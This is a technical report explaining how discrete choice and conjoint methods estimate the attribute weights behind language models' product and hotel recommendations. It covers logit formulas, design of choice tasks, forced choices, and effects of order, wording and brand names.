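# Estimating the attribute weights behind language models' recommendations with discrete choice and conjoint methods

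## Background: how choice experiments infer weights from choices

Discrete choice and conjoint methods are statistical tools for estimating how much each feature of an option counts in a choice. Psychologists, economists and market researchers developed them to study people's choices, such as whether to commute by car or train. Researchers now also apply them to language models, the systems behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, because people have begun to ask those assistants what to buy and where to stay. Roughly 40% of US travellers used generative AI to plan a trip during 2025, according to industry tracking cited in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026).

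Suppose a language model has to pick one of two hotel rooms for a traveller. Room A costs $200 a night, has a city view and comes with free cancellation. Room B costs $250, has a harbour view and is non-refundable. (Price, view and cancellation terms are three of the seven features that Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) varied in a real version of this task, in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*) If the model picks Room B, the harbour view may have outweighed the extra $50 and the lost refund, since it is B's only advantage. But one choice doesn't show whether the view barely outweighed them or would have done so even at twice the price. The model might also have favoured whichever room came second in the prompt, or it might pick A if asked again. A researcher therefore gives the model many such pairs, varying the price, view and cancellation terms, and looks for the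 set of weights that best accounts for all the answers together.

### Attributes, utility and the logit formula

Attributes are the features that vary, and levels are the values an attribute can take. For example, $200 and $250 are two levels of the attribute price. A choice set is the group of options that appear together, and a choice task is one question about one choice set.

To get from choices to weights, the researcher needs some assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the random utility model. It gives every option a number, its utility, and assumes that the chooser takes the option with the highest number:

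Uᵢ = β·xᵢ + εᵢ

The subscript i labels the option, so Uᵢ is the utility of option i. The symbol xᵢ stands for that option's levels written as numbers: the price in dollars, 1 for a harbour view and 0 for a city view, 1 for free cancellation and 0 for none. β is the list of weights, one for each attribute, which market researchers also call part-worths. The product β·xᵢ is the sum of each level multiplied by its weight, and it is the fixed part of the utility. The last term, εᵢ, is the random part, which covers everything that affects the choice but isn't among the listed attributes.

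Some made-up weights show how this works for the two rooms.

| Attribute | Room A | Room B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $200 | $250 | −0.02 per dollar |
| View | city | harbour | +1.2 for harbour |
| Cancellation | free | none | +0.6 for free |

The fixed utility of Room A is −4.0 + 0.6 = −3.4, and that of Room B is −5.0 + 1.2 = −3.8. Only the difference of 0.4 in favour of Room A affects the choice. The negative signs don't matter, because adding the same amount to both utilities would leave the difference unchanged. With these weights, a harbour view makes up for $60 of price, because 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. Room B costs $50 more and lacks the refund, which is worth another $30. The view doesn't make up for this $80 total, so Room B is chosen less often.

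It does not lose every time, because of the random part. How often it loses depends on what one assumes about ε. The most common assumption is that each option's ε is an independent draw from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). This gives the logit model, in which the probability of choosing option i is

Pᵢ = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ)

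The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, and Σⱼ adds up the results for every option j in the choice set, including option i. An option's probability is therefore its own result divided by the total.

The Gumbel assumption is useful because it keeps the algebra short. If V is the fixed part β·x and the random part of option i equals t, then option i beats a rival j when the rival's random part is below t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ, which has probability exp(−exp(−(t + Vᵢ − Vⱼ))). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals and averaging over the distribution of t gives 1 / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ − Vᵢ), which is the logit formula in another form.

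The formula gives Room A a 60% probability of being chosen and Room B 40%. If Room B's price fell by $20, each room would have a 50% probability. If every weight were five times as large, the trade-off between view and price would stay at $60, but Room A would be chosen 88% of the time. The weights therefore reflect both how the attributes trade off against each other and the scale, which is how large the utilities are relative to the noise. With no noise, the chooser would always take the room with the higher fixed utility.

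### Where the methods come from

The idea of using noisy choices for measurement is almost a century old. Thurstone observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a person who compares the same two things on different occasions does not always give the same answer. In one of his examples, an observer compares specimens of handwriting. The more consistently the observer judges one specimen better than another, the further apart the two must lie on the observer's scale of excellence. Thurstone turned this into a formula by assuming that the observer's impressions of each specimen are normally distributed. In the simplest version, if an observer prefers one specimen 76% of the time, the distance between the two is about one standard deviation of the impressions that a single specimen produces. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a different approach to a similar model in his 1959 book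 *Individual Choice Behavior*. He assigned each option a positive number and made the probability of choosing it proportional to that number, which gives the logit formula if the number is exp(β·x).

In 1974, the economist Daniel McFadden brought attributes and economic theory into choice models with a method he called conditional logit analysis. The formula was not new, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), credits him with deriving it from a population of people who each maximize their own utility. The Academy also notes that psychologists saw choice itself as random, while McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and it only appeared random because the analyst cannot observe everything that matters to the person choosing.

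Both readings apply to a language model. Most assistants run at a temperature setting that makes them sample each word instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same question can get different answers, much as it did with Thurstone's observers. At temperature zero most of that variation goes away, but a fitted logit model will usually still get some of the choices wrong. These errors are McFadden's kind of noise, which comes from the wording, the order of the rooms, or some combination of attributes that the researcher left out of β.

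McFadden tested his approach on the BART rail system in San Francisco before it opened. As he recalls in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all work trips, his team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. Errors in separate parts of a choice model can cancel out in the total, so an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights are accurate.

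Conjoint analysis developed separately, in marketing. In 1971 Paul Green and Vithala Rao proposed using conjoint measurement, a technique from mathematical psychology, to work out what buyers value in a product. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes their paper as a first attempt and counts hundreds of applications over the next fifteen years. Early conjoint studies often asked people to rank or rate products. The most common kind now asks them to choose between products, which makes it the same as a discrete choice experiment.

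Most studies of language models borrow from a more recent version of the method, which the political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). They wanted to separate the effects of attributes that vary together. In an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration, researchers had changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin all at once, so they couldn't tell which of the three had influenced readers. A hotel study would have the same problem if every harbour-view room were also expensive. The solution is to draw the level of every attribute at random, separately for each option. Over many tasks, harbour-view and city-view rooms then have the same prices on average, so a difference in how often they are chosen is an effect of the view. This works even if each chooser sees only a small fraction of the possible options.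 The paper's experiment on presidential candidates had eight attributes, enough for 186,624 different candidates, and each respondent saw six pairs.

### Standing in for people, or choosing for them

Researchers put choice tasks to language models for two quite different purposes, and the results can look alike on the page.

One purpose of giving choice experiments to language models is to learn about people. The model answers as a survey respondent, and the researcher hopes its answers resemble a person's. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans the same pairs of life stories, which varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other attributes, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with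 a correlation of 0.33 against 0.22, partly because the model was more consistent than people when shown the same pair again.

The other purpose, and the subject of this report, is to learn about the language model itself when it chooses or recommends on someone's behalf. Its choices don't have to match human ones. If a booking assistant gives price far less weight than real people do, that is a finding its users may want to know about, whereas the same result from a simulated respondent would mean the simulation had failed.

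The assistant's own tendencies matter because users leave many of their preferences unstated. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, point out that an agent never directly observes what its user wants and has to rely on proxies such as the prompt, earlier conversations and past purchases. A traveller who asks for "a nice room, not too expensive" has not said how many dollars a harbour view is worth. To choose between Room A and Room B, the assistant still has to put some value on the view, and a choice experiment measures that value.

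### What "preference" means here

When this report says that a language model "prefers" cheaper rooms or "gives weight" to the view, it means that the model's choices look as they would if it added up weighted attributes, with some noise, and picked the option with the highest total. This does not imply that the model wants anything or that the network stores a number for how much price matters.

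This restraint is as old as the methods. Thurstone gave the process behind a judgment a neutral name and told readers to think of it as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical as they liked, because his law did not depend on the nature of the process. Hainmueller and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic about how respondents reach their observed decisions". This agnosticism is necessary because a model can find weights even for a chooser that never adds attributes up. For example, a chooser might always take the cheaper room unless the prices are within $20 of each other, and in that case take the room with the better view. A logit model fitted to its choices would still find a negative weight on price and a positive one on the view, and it would predict many of the choices correctly.

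An as-if description still makes predictions, so it can be wrong. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested such predictions by having language models from four families choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and neither option in a pair was better on every attribute. They fitted a logit model to the answers on 400 problems per theme and used it to predict the answers on 100 new ones. It got 80.4% right, compared with about half for guessing. That is good evidence of a systematic relationship between the attributes and the choices. It does not guarantee that a single set of weights fits all of a language model's choices. Checking that requires other tests, such as looking for cases where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

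### Why asking for reasons is not enough

A language model will readily explain its choices, so why not just ask? *Alignment Revisited* (2025) frames the issue in terms of stated preferences, which are the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences, which are the patterns in its decisions on concrete cases. *Alignment Revisited* takes this distinction from economics, where people's reports about themselves and their behaviour often come apart. (The terms can confuse. Economists file conjoint experiments under stated preference, because the options are hypothetical. In work on language models, choices in those same experiments usually count as revealed.)

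Along with each choice, Freedman and Toni asked the model to name the attribute that had mattered most, and they compared its answer with the attribute that contributed most according to the fitted logit model. An attribute's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two options. In the hotel example, price would be the main driver of a choice of Room A, because its contribution of $50 × 0.02 = 1.0 exceeds the 0.6 for free cancellation. The named attribute matched the estimated one 61.0% of the time. The most extreme case was GPT-5-nano answering without step-by-step reasoning. On the software problems, the logit model predicted 86.5% of its choices, but GPT-5-nano named the estimated driver in only 36.8%. Having models reason before answering raised the match rate in three of the four families and lowered it in the other. Asking in a separate conversation for a score on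 each attribute, instead of a single name, gave about the same overall match rate, 61.3%.

Some of this gap probably comes from the logit model used to estimate the driver, which mispredicts about a fifth of the choices, and from cases where two attributes contribute almost equally, so that naming either one is a fair answer. The stated reasons were also not arbitrary. When the researchers replaced one drug attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the language models almost never named it, and it was almost never the estimated driver.

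Even an honest and accurate reason gives less information than a weight. "I chose it for the view" explains one choice, but a weight would also show the traveller whether the model would still have chosen the hotel at $300. When giving reasons, models also tend to leave out influences that nobody would offer as a justification. In the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, which covered twelve mostly older models, ranking attributes by how often a model cited them gave fairly similar results to ranking them by estimated influence (correlations between 0.59 and 0.85). But the models often cited the hotel's brand, which had hardly any effect on their choices. They rarely mentioned a hotel's place in the list, although being listed first helped a hotel about as much as cutting its price by $12 a night.

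## Designing the choice tasks

A choice experiment can only estimate weights for attributes that vary, so the researcher first has to decide which attributes to include and which levels each can take.

### Attributes and levels

One way to choose attributes is to reuse those from an earlier study. Reusens and colleagues took their seven from a study of human guests at a Hong Kong hotel, which also gave them human estimates for comparison. The rooms differed in price, view, cancellation terms, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar contents and whether guests got a free smartphone. Any combination could occur, so a room on the 26th floor with a harbour view could cost as little as the plainest room.

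Choice tasks can also start from real products. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) used 179 New York hotels. Each hotel kept its star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities, but every time it appeared it got a new price from its own listed range, a new room type, new breakfast and cancellation terms, and a slightly different review score. Drawing prices from each hotel's own range rules out absurd options such as a one-star hotel at $1,500, but hotels with more stars still tend to cost more.

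In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Amazon listings. Their logit model has a separate constant for each product, which captures the effect of everything about the product that stays fixed, such as its brand.

The spacing of an attribute's levels also affects how much it influences the choices. If all rooms cost between $200 and $205, price will hardly matter, and if they cost between $50 and $5,000, price will outweigh almost everything else. Allouah and colleagues aimed for changes large enough to affect the choice but small enough that a listing remained the same sort of product.

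Studies of people also have to limit how much each respondent reads. *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* had nine attributes but showed only four at a time to prevent fatigue. Language models don't get tired in this way, and hiding an attribute from them has a drawback, because they may infer its level.

### Options per task

Most studies of language models use pairs, since each answer is then a single comparison. Larger choice sets look more like a real search page, and each answer gives more information because the model has chosen one option over several others. Allouah and colleagues showed eight products at once, in two rows of four.

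Kireyev used both pairs and triples, and the language models' order by price sensitivity was nearly the same in both formats (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.90). Weights estimated from pairs also carry over to longer lists, though far from perfectly. They correctly predicted the choice among five hotels 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Some experiments add the option of buying nothing. In *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation*, Talebi (2024) gives an example with two roses and a third option of buying neither, whose utility is set at zero. A constant added to the utility of both roses measures how attractive buying a rose is compared with buying neither. Without such an option, an experiment can show which hotel a model recommends over the others, but not whether it would have advised the traveller to keep looking.

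### Which combinations to show

A full factorial design contains every combination of levels. Reusens and colleagues used attributes that give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 480 different rooms, which could form 114,960 pairs. They instead used a random design that paired each room once, which made 240 tasks.

Whatever the selection, the attributes must not vary together. Suppose every city-view room costs $200, every harbour-view room costs $250, and the model picks the harbour view 55% of the time. Each row of this table shows weights that would produce exactly that result.

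| Weight per dollar | Weight on harbour view | Harbour share at $50 extra | Harbour share at $100 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | +1.2 | 55% | 31% |
| −0.002 | +0.3 | 55% | 52% |
| +0.004 | 0 | 55% | 60% |

In the first row, the model gives the view a positive weight and price a negative one, while in the last row it gives the view zero weight and price a positive one. Adding more tasks at the same two prices could never distinguish these sets of weights, but a few tasks in which the harbour view costs $100 extra would, as the last column shows.

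Real product ranges often have this problem in a milder form. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offers each product in five tiers from budget to luxury, and the better item in a pair typically costs 2.2 times as much. These pairs suit the paper's purpose, which is to test how a sentence of context shifts the choice, but they would make it hard to separate the effect of price from that of quality. Even a partial correlation increases the number of tasks needed for a given precision. With two attributes and weights near zero, a correlation of 0.9 between their differences requires about five times as many tasks as uncorrelated differences would.

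Statisticians measure how much a set of tasks can teach with the information matrix. For a single pair it is

P(1 − P) · d dᵀ

Here P is the probability that the model picks the first option, and d lists the differences between the two options on each attribute. d dᵀ is a table of these differences multiplied by one another. Summing the tables over all tasks and inverting the result gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights. If two attributes always vary together, the sum has no inverse, which is the harbour-view problem in algebraic form.

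If both rooms have the same view, the difference in the formula is zero and the pair gives no direct information about the view's weight. This happens in about half of the pairs when the 480 rooms are paired at random.

A D-efficient design avoids much of this waste by keeping the D-error low. The D-error is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, raised to the power 1/K, where K is the number of weights. A computer starts with a set of tasks, swaps options in and out, and keeps the swaps that lower the D-error. The resulting designs tend to have uncorrelated attributes, levels that appear equally often, and little overlap between the options in a task.

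P depends on the weights, which are not yet known. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020) recommends a pilot study that assumes all weights are zero, followed by a second design based on the pilot's estimates. Talebi notes that wrong assumptions about the weights may give a less efficient design than assuming zeros.

Efficiency matters most when answers are scarce. *Informing a target product profile for rapid tests*, a study of African healthcare workers, had 96 possible products and needed at least 12 tasks. Because 12 tasks would have taken each person more than half an hour, the researchers split them into two blocks of six. Kireyev collected up to 7,200 answers per language model. At that volume a random design is usually good enough. It is also not tuned to one assumed formula, so it includes the odd combinations a researcher needs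 to check whether, say, the view counts for less in expensive rooms.

### How many tasks

The number of tasks depends on how small a weight the researcher wants to detect. In the simplest case, with only one unknown weight β and pairs that differ by one unit of that attribute, the estimate reaches the usual 5% significance level at about

N = 1.96² / (P(1 − P) · β²)

Detecting a view weight of 1.2 takes about 15 tasks, while detecting a weight of 0.3 takes about 175. These are minimums, because roughly half of all experiments with exactly that many tasks would still miss the effect, and real designs estimate many weights at once.

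The tasks must also differ from each other. At temperature zero, 1,000 copies of one pair give little more information than one copy. Kireyev showed each pair of hotels four times but redrew the prices and other variable attributes each time.

### Pairs with an obvious winner

In choice research, one option dominates another when it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Such pairs provide almost no information about trade-offs, because any weights with the expected signs predict the same choice. If a room is $50 cheaper and also has the harbour view and free cancellation, a model will pick it whether its weights imply that the view is worth $6 or $600.

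The information formula also shows that these pairs provide little information about the weights, and even less when the model is more consistent. With the made-up weights from the background section, the better room has an advantage of 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.8, so the model chooses it 94% of the time. P(1 − P) is then 0.054, about a fifth of the 0.25 that an evenly matched pair gives. For a more consistent model, with weights five times as large, P(1 − P) falls below one in a million.

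Random designs produce many tasks with a dominant option. For the 480 hotel rooms, if higher floors count as better, about 19% of random pairs have one, or roughly 45 of the 240 tasks.

Tasks with a dominated option are still useful as a check on competence. The healthcare study added one to each block to see whether respondents were paying attention. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3% and 8% of the students in each profession chose a dominated option.

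Allouah and colleagues ran the same kind of check on shopping agents, using listings that were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated. With a discount of only 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheapest item more than 63% of the time, and GPT-4o more than 25%. When one product's rating was 0.1 points higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Failures were rarer in newer models and when the differences were larger.

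A model that fails this kind of check may not be confused, because in a logit model a tiny price difference should have only a tiny effect. Even with the steepest price response Kireyev found, in GPT-5.4, a 1% discount would raise an item's chance of being chosen from among eight identical ones from 12.5% to only about 13%. By that standard, even the older shopping agents were remarkably good at spotting the discount, probably because nothing else distinguished the listings. Passing these checks therefore shows that a model can read and compare the options, but it is weak evidence of how heavily price will count once other attributes differ.

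### What the model fills in for itself

Dominance also depends on everyone agreeing which direction is better for each attribute, and a lower price is not always seen as better. A traveller may suspect that something is wrong with a very cheap hotel room. A language model can make the same inference, in which case changing only the price also changes the room's apparent quality.

Gui and Toubia (2023) studied this problem in simulated shoppers in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In a later revision, they tested GPT-4o mini with 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They first asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product and a later expiry date.

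The researchers then asked whether the customer would buy. Among about 1,000 Americans who answered a similar survey, demand fell steadily as prices rose. The model's demand curve was an upside-down U, with fewer purchases at both low and high prices, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

They attribute this to an ambiguous prompt. It could be read as a question about what a customer does when an experimenter sets the price, or about what customers do when they happen to come across that price in a shop. In the second case, the price gives information about the product and the shop. The two questions have the same wording but different correct answers, so even a perfect model would get one wrong.

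Randomizing prices measures how the displayed price changes a model's recommendation, including the effect of anything the model infers from the price. A hotel considering a discount wants to know this total effect. But implied willingness to pay is supposed to compare an attribute with money while quality stays the same. If a higher price also suggests higher quality, the estimated price weight is too close to zero, and dividing by it makes every dollar value too large.

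Kireyev's results contain a hint of this. For GPT-5.4 Nano, rooms in the second-cheapest tenth of the price range had a utility 0.62 higher than rooms in the cheapest tenth, even though the prompt listed star ratings and review scores.

Gui and Toubia found that stating more attributes helps only up to a point. With 14 demographic details about each simulated shopper, the predicted purchase rates were off by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but the error rose again as they added more traits, reaching 0.193 with all 30. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

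When told that a competing soft drink cost $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers vary much more, since many of them don't know the other price or don't care.

A choice task with two hotels has this remedy built in, because it always shows both prices for the same night in the same city. The model can't infer from one hotel's high price that all hotels are expensive that week, although it can still infer that this hotel is better. The Coca-Cola result is also a good reason to vary several attributes at once, so that the model can't settle every task by comparing two numbers.

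Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price had been drawn at random. The error fell for every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. Their new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, so the randomization notice may not account for all of the improvement. The notice would also be odd in an assistant's instructions, since real prices are not random. For models that make recommendations, it makes more sense to run the same tasks with and without the notice and measure how much the price weight changes.

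Models can also guess about attributes other than price. Reusens and colleagues' prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails. When they removed the explanation, the value that Llama 3.3 70B placed on club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. The longer text may have drawn more attention to the attribute, or the model may have assumed a less generous club when the prompt didn't describe it, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

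### What the prompt has to fix

The biggest omission in most prompts is a description of the user. Kireyev told the model only that it was booking a room in New York for one night. Allouah and colleagues told the model that the shopper had given no particular requirements and that it should consider what would suit a typical person. Both approaches are reasonable, but a model may weigh price differently when it is told to consider a typical person than when no person is mentioned.

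Information about the user can change the estimates greatly. In Reusens and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o valued club access at HK$1,349 a night with no information about the user, HK$160 for a student travelling on a tight budget, and HK$12,730 for a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. The last figure is about four times the price of the most expensive room. It is so high because the calculation divides by the price weight, which is very small when someone else pays. For the student, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, which left no trade-offs to estimate.

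Attribute weights depend on both the model and the prompt, so none of these numbers is GPT-4o's true valuation of a hotel club. A report of a model's weights should include the prompt used to estimate them.

If the prompt sets a budget of "no more than $300", a language model that follows instructions will reject a $310 room however it would otherwise weigh price. A logit model fitted to options on both sides of the limit would mix this cutoff with the ordinary price trade-off. It is cleaner to keep every option within the budget or to leave the budget out.

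The researcher must also decide whether to let the model reason before it answers. When Kireyev asked for written reasoning first, the dollar value of a review point fell in all five models that completed the test, including a drop from $1,020 to $147 for Phi-4 Mini. Adding a short description of the client raised the dollar value in all six models tested. The models' ranking from most price-sensitive to most quality-sensitive changed much less than the dollar amounts did, so comparisons between models under one prompt are safer than any single amount. For an audit of a particular assistant, the best setting is the one its users get.

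### Forcing a choice

Nearly all of these experiments make the model pick an option even when it has no real preference. Reusens and colleagues, for example, told the model that it "must" decide and should answer only A or B.

Including a neutral option can greatly change the results of a choice task. *Utility Engineering* used forced choices and concluded that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and also found a hierarchy, as they report in *Randomness, Not Representation*. When they added a midpoint labelled "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

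*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated and revealed preferences of 24 language models across 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. Stated preferences came from general questions about which of two values should take priority, and revealed preferences came from 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal" or "it depends", they did so on 48.2% to 100% of the general questions, depending on the model.

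With forced choices throughout, the ranking of values that Llama 3.1 405B stated had a correlation of about 0.2 with the ranking its decisions revealed. Allowing neutral answers to the general questions, and leaving those answers out of the ranking, raised the correlation to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so many answers were neutral that the revealed rankings were based on the few decisions that remained.

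The drawback of forcing a choice is that it can make indifference look like a preference. At temperature zero, a model that is nearly indifferent between two rooms will still print the same letter each time. The label or the order of the rooms may determine which letter it prints, which is one reason to randomize both.

Forced choices are closer to what a booking assistant does, because it has to book something. If it favours chain hotels whenever two rooms are otherwise equal, the chains get the bookings, even if the assistant would have answered "no preference" if given that option. A neutral answer can also reflect what a model has learned is proper to say. GPT-4o may have learned that ranking nationalities is improper, but that doesn't tell us how it would allocate scarce medicine if it had to. Forced choices can also measure weak preferences, since a harbour view that the model picks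 52% of the time gets a weight close to zero.

For models that make recommendations, the case for forcing a choice seems stronger, provided that the researcher repeats some of the tasks with a neutral option and reports how often the model takes it. That rate shows how many of the forced choices the model would have declined to make. "It depends" deserves closer attention than "no preference", because in a real conversation an assistant could follow it with a question about the traveller's budget. Weights from forced choices describe what the model does when it can't ask a follow-up question.

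## Renaming, rewording and reordering the options

Suppose a booking assistant recommends Room A, but switches to Room B when the two descriptions trade places in the prompt. Neither room has changed, so their attributes can't explain the switch. Order is a presentation factor, meaning that it affects how the prompt displays an option without changing the option itself. Others are the option's label, the phrasing and length of its description, and whether the description is framed in terms of gains or losses. A brand name is harder to classify because it can also give the model information about the hotel.

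The researcher chooses the order, labels and phrasing at random for every task, independently of the attribute levels. Two orders, two sets of labels and three phrasings make 12 versions, and each should appear with every kind of room. Randomizing keeps a model's habit of picking the first room, for example, from being mistaken for a preference for harbour views. But it only prevents this error in the weights averaged across versions, so the researcher should also record which version produced each answer and check whether the weights differ between versions.

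### Two ways presentation can matter

The random utility model needs three more terms for this. In version r of a task,

Uᵢ = (β + δᵣ)·xᵢ + γᵣ + π·fᵢ + εᵢ

β now holds the weights in a reference version, and δᵣ is the amount by which each weight changes in version r. γᵣ is a fixed bonus or penalty for the option that carries the name or phrase being tested. (If both options carried it, it would cancel out.) fᵢ is 1 for the option listed first and 0 for the other, so π is the value of being listed first.

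With the made-up weights from the background section, Room A has a 60% chance of being chosen. If Room B is given a famous name with γ = 0.8, Room A's chance falls to 40%. The name is worth $40, but a harbour view is still worth $60 and free cancellation $30. If there is instead no famous name, but a new wording emphasises the risk of losing one's money and doubles the weight on free cancellation, Room A's chance rises from 60% to 73% and free cancellation is worth $60.

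The famous name shifts the choices but doesn't change the trade-offs, so one set of weights still describes the model. The change of wording makes the weight on free cancellation depend on which wording is used. A test of γᵣ = 0 can detect only the first kind of effect, and a test of δᵣ = 0 is used for the second.

### Testing whether the weights change

Comparing the estimated weights directly across wordings would be misleading, because a wording that makes the answers noisier shrinks all the weights. This made-up example has three wordings. Under each, a model answers 400 pairs that differ only by $50 in price and 400 that differ only in the view.

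| Wording | Cheaper room chosen | Harbour view chosen | Weight on $50 | Weight on view | Value of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73% | 77% | 0.99 | 1.21 | $61 |
| Wordy | 62% | 65% | 0.49 | 0.62 | $63 |
| Scenic | 62% | 77% | 0.49 | 1.21 | $123 |

The wordy version halves the weights on both price and the view, leaving the trade-off between them nearly unchanged. The scenic version halves only the weight on price, which doubles the value of the view relative to price.

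*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes a likelihood-ratio test that distinguishes these cases. The researcher first fits each version separately and adds up the log-likelihoods, which measure how well the fitted weights predict the answers. The researcher then fits one set of weights to both versions, multiplying the weights in the second version by a free scale factor. If δᵣ = 0, this restriction should hardly worsen the fit. Twice the drop in log-likelihood then follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of attribute weights in an ordinary logit model.

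With two weights, the test has one degree of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 3.84. The statistic for plain versus wordy wording is about 0.02, so the test finds no change in the weights beyond scale. For plain versus scenic wording it is 7.6, which rejects δᵣ = 0. The researcher tests whether the scales are also equal only if the first test does not reject. For plain versus wordy wording, this second statistic is about 25, so a researcher who had assumed equal scales from the start would have wrongly concluded that the wording changed the relative weights.

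Any γᵣ should stay free throughout, and it can be tested separately. Suppose we show the model 400 pairs of identical rooms, with a name added to one room in each pair, and it picks the named room 240 times. Then γᵣ is 0.41, or about $20 at the plain wording's price weight, and the test statistic for γᵣ = 0 is 16. This experiment provides no evidence about δᵣ, however many pairs it uses, because identical rooms have no attribute differences for δᵣ to act on.

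Experiments with people have produced most of these patterns. Jin and colleagues cite a study of environmental policies in which adding labels changed the average appeal of the options (γᵣ) but not the attribute weights (δᵣ), once the researchers allowed for scale. In a study of energy technologies, labels changed the estimated weights but did not change most of the implied prices, which is the pattern a change of scale would produce. Jin and colleagues' own survey of 198 Beijing residents showed the names of travel modes, such as car and taxi, either as column headings or as one more attribute, and the weights did not differ significantly between the two formats. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics* applied the same kind of test to a reminder shown partway through a survey on livestock markets. It rejected equal weights only at the 10% level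 and found no significant change in scale.

### Names that carry information

"Room A" is only a label, and renaming it "Room 1" gives the model no new information. A name like "Hilton" can be informative, because a model may have learned from its training data that Hilton rooms are clean or that guests complain about the fees. A large γᵣ for such a name may reflect a sensible use of knowledge that the listed attributes leave out. A job candidate's name carries information about gender and often race, which an employer should not use.

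A three-arm design helps separate these influences by presenting the same product description under the product's real name, an invented name, or another real brand's name.

| Contrast | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Real name against invented name | The full effect of the real name, including anything the model remembers about this product |
| Another real brand against invented name | The advantage of a familiar name, less any penalty because the description doesn't fit it |
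| Real name against another real brand | The difference between the two brands, plus that penalty |

A researcher can isolate the effect of fame by adding a second swapped brand that is less famous than the first. Neither brand fits the description, so the penalty for the mismatch should roughly cancel when the researcher compares the two.

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) used a design of this kind on 24 shopping questions from the Italian market. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked five product pages, and the researchers changed the names on one of them. That page's average rank fell from 3.21 under its real names to 3.65 under invented ones. Inventing only the product's name accounted for 0.14 of the 0.44-position drop, replacing the true brand with a less-known real one accounted for another 0.11, and replacing that brand with an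 invented one accounted for the remaining 0.19.

Fame mattered little among real brands. The better-known swapped brand ranked only 0.05 positions above the less-known one, a difference that was not significant. The models seem to have favoured brands they recognized, largely regardless of their popularity. Any name swap is weakened if the description reveals the original brand, as it sometimes may. When asked to guess the brand from the page with its names removed, the models were right 38% of the time, but Monaco and colleagues found no relationship between these guesses and the size of the name effect.

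A brand name can decide every choice between otherwise identical products and still be outweighed by a small difference in another attribute. Chu and Hou (*Incumbent Advantage*, 2026) showed three models one real skincare brand and nine fictional ones with identical specifications, and the real brand won all 670 trials. In pairs, however, the fictional brand won 64% to 80% of the time when it had a small advantage in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. Chu and Hou estimated by interpolation that a rating 0.075 stars higher or a price 7.3% lower was enough to offset the real brand's name.

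They describe the brand as a tiebreaker and say it matters most when product quality is middling. Even a constant γᵣ moves choice probabilities most when the options are closely matched, so that pattern alone wouldn't show that a name changes the other weights. Stronger evidence is that the fictional brand won about 5% of pairs with no rating advantage and most pairs with the smallest one, yet larger advantages added little. A logit model with a constant weight on ratings would predict that the brand's share kept climbing towards 100%. Some of the flattening may come from averaging over different models, because at the smallest advantage the fictional brand beat the real one in 92% of trials with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

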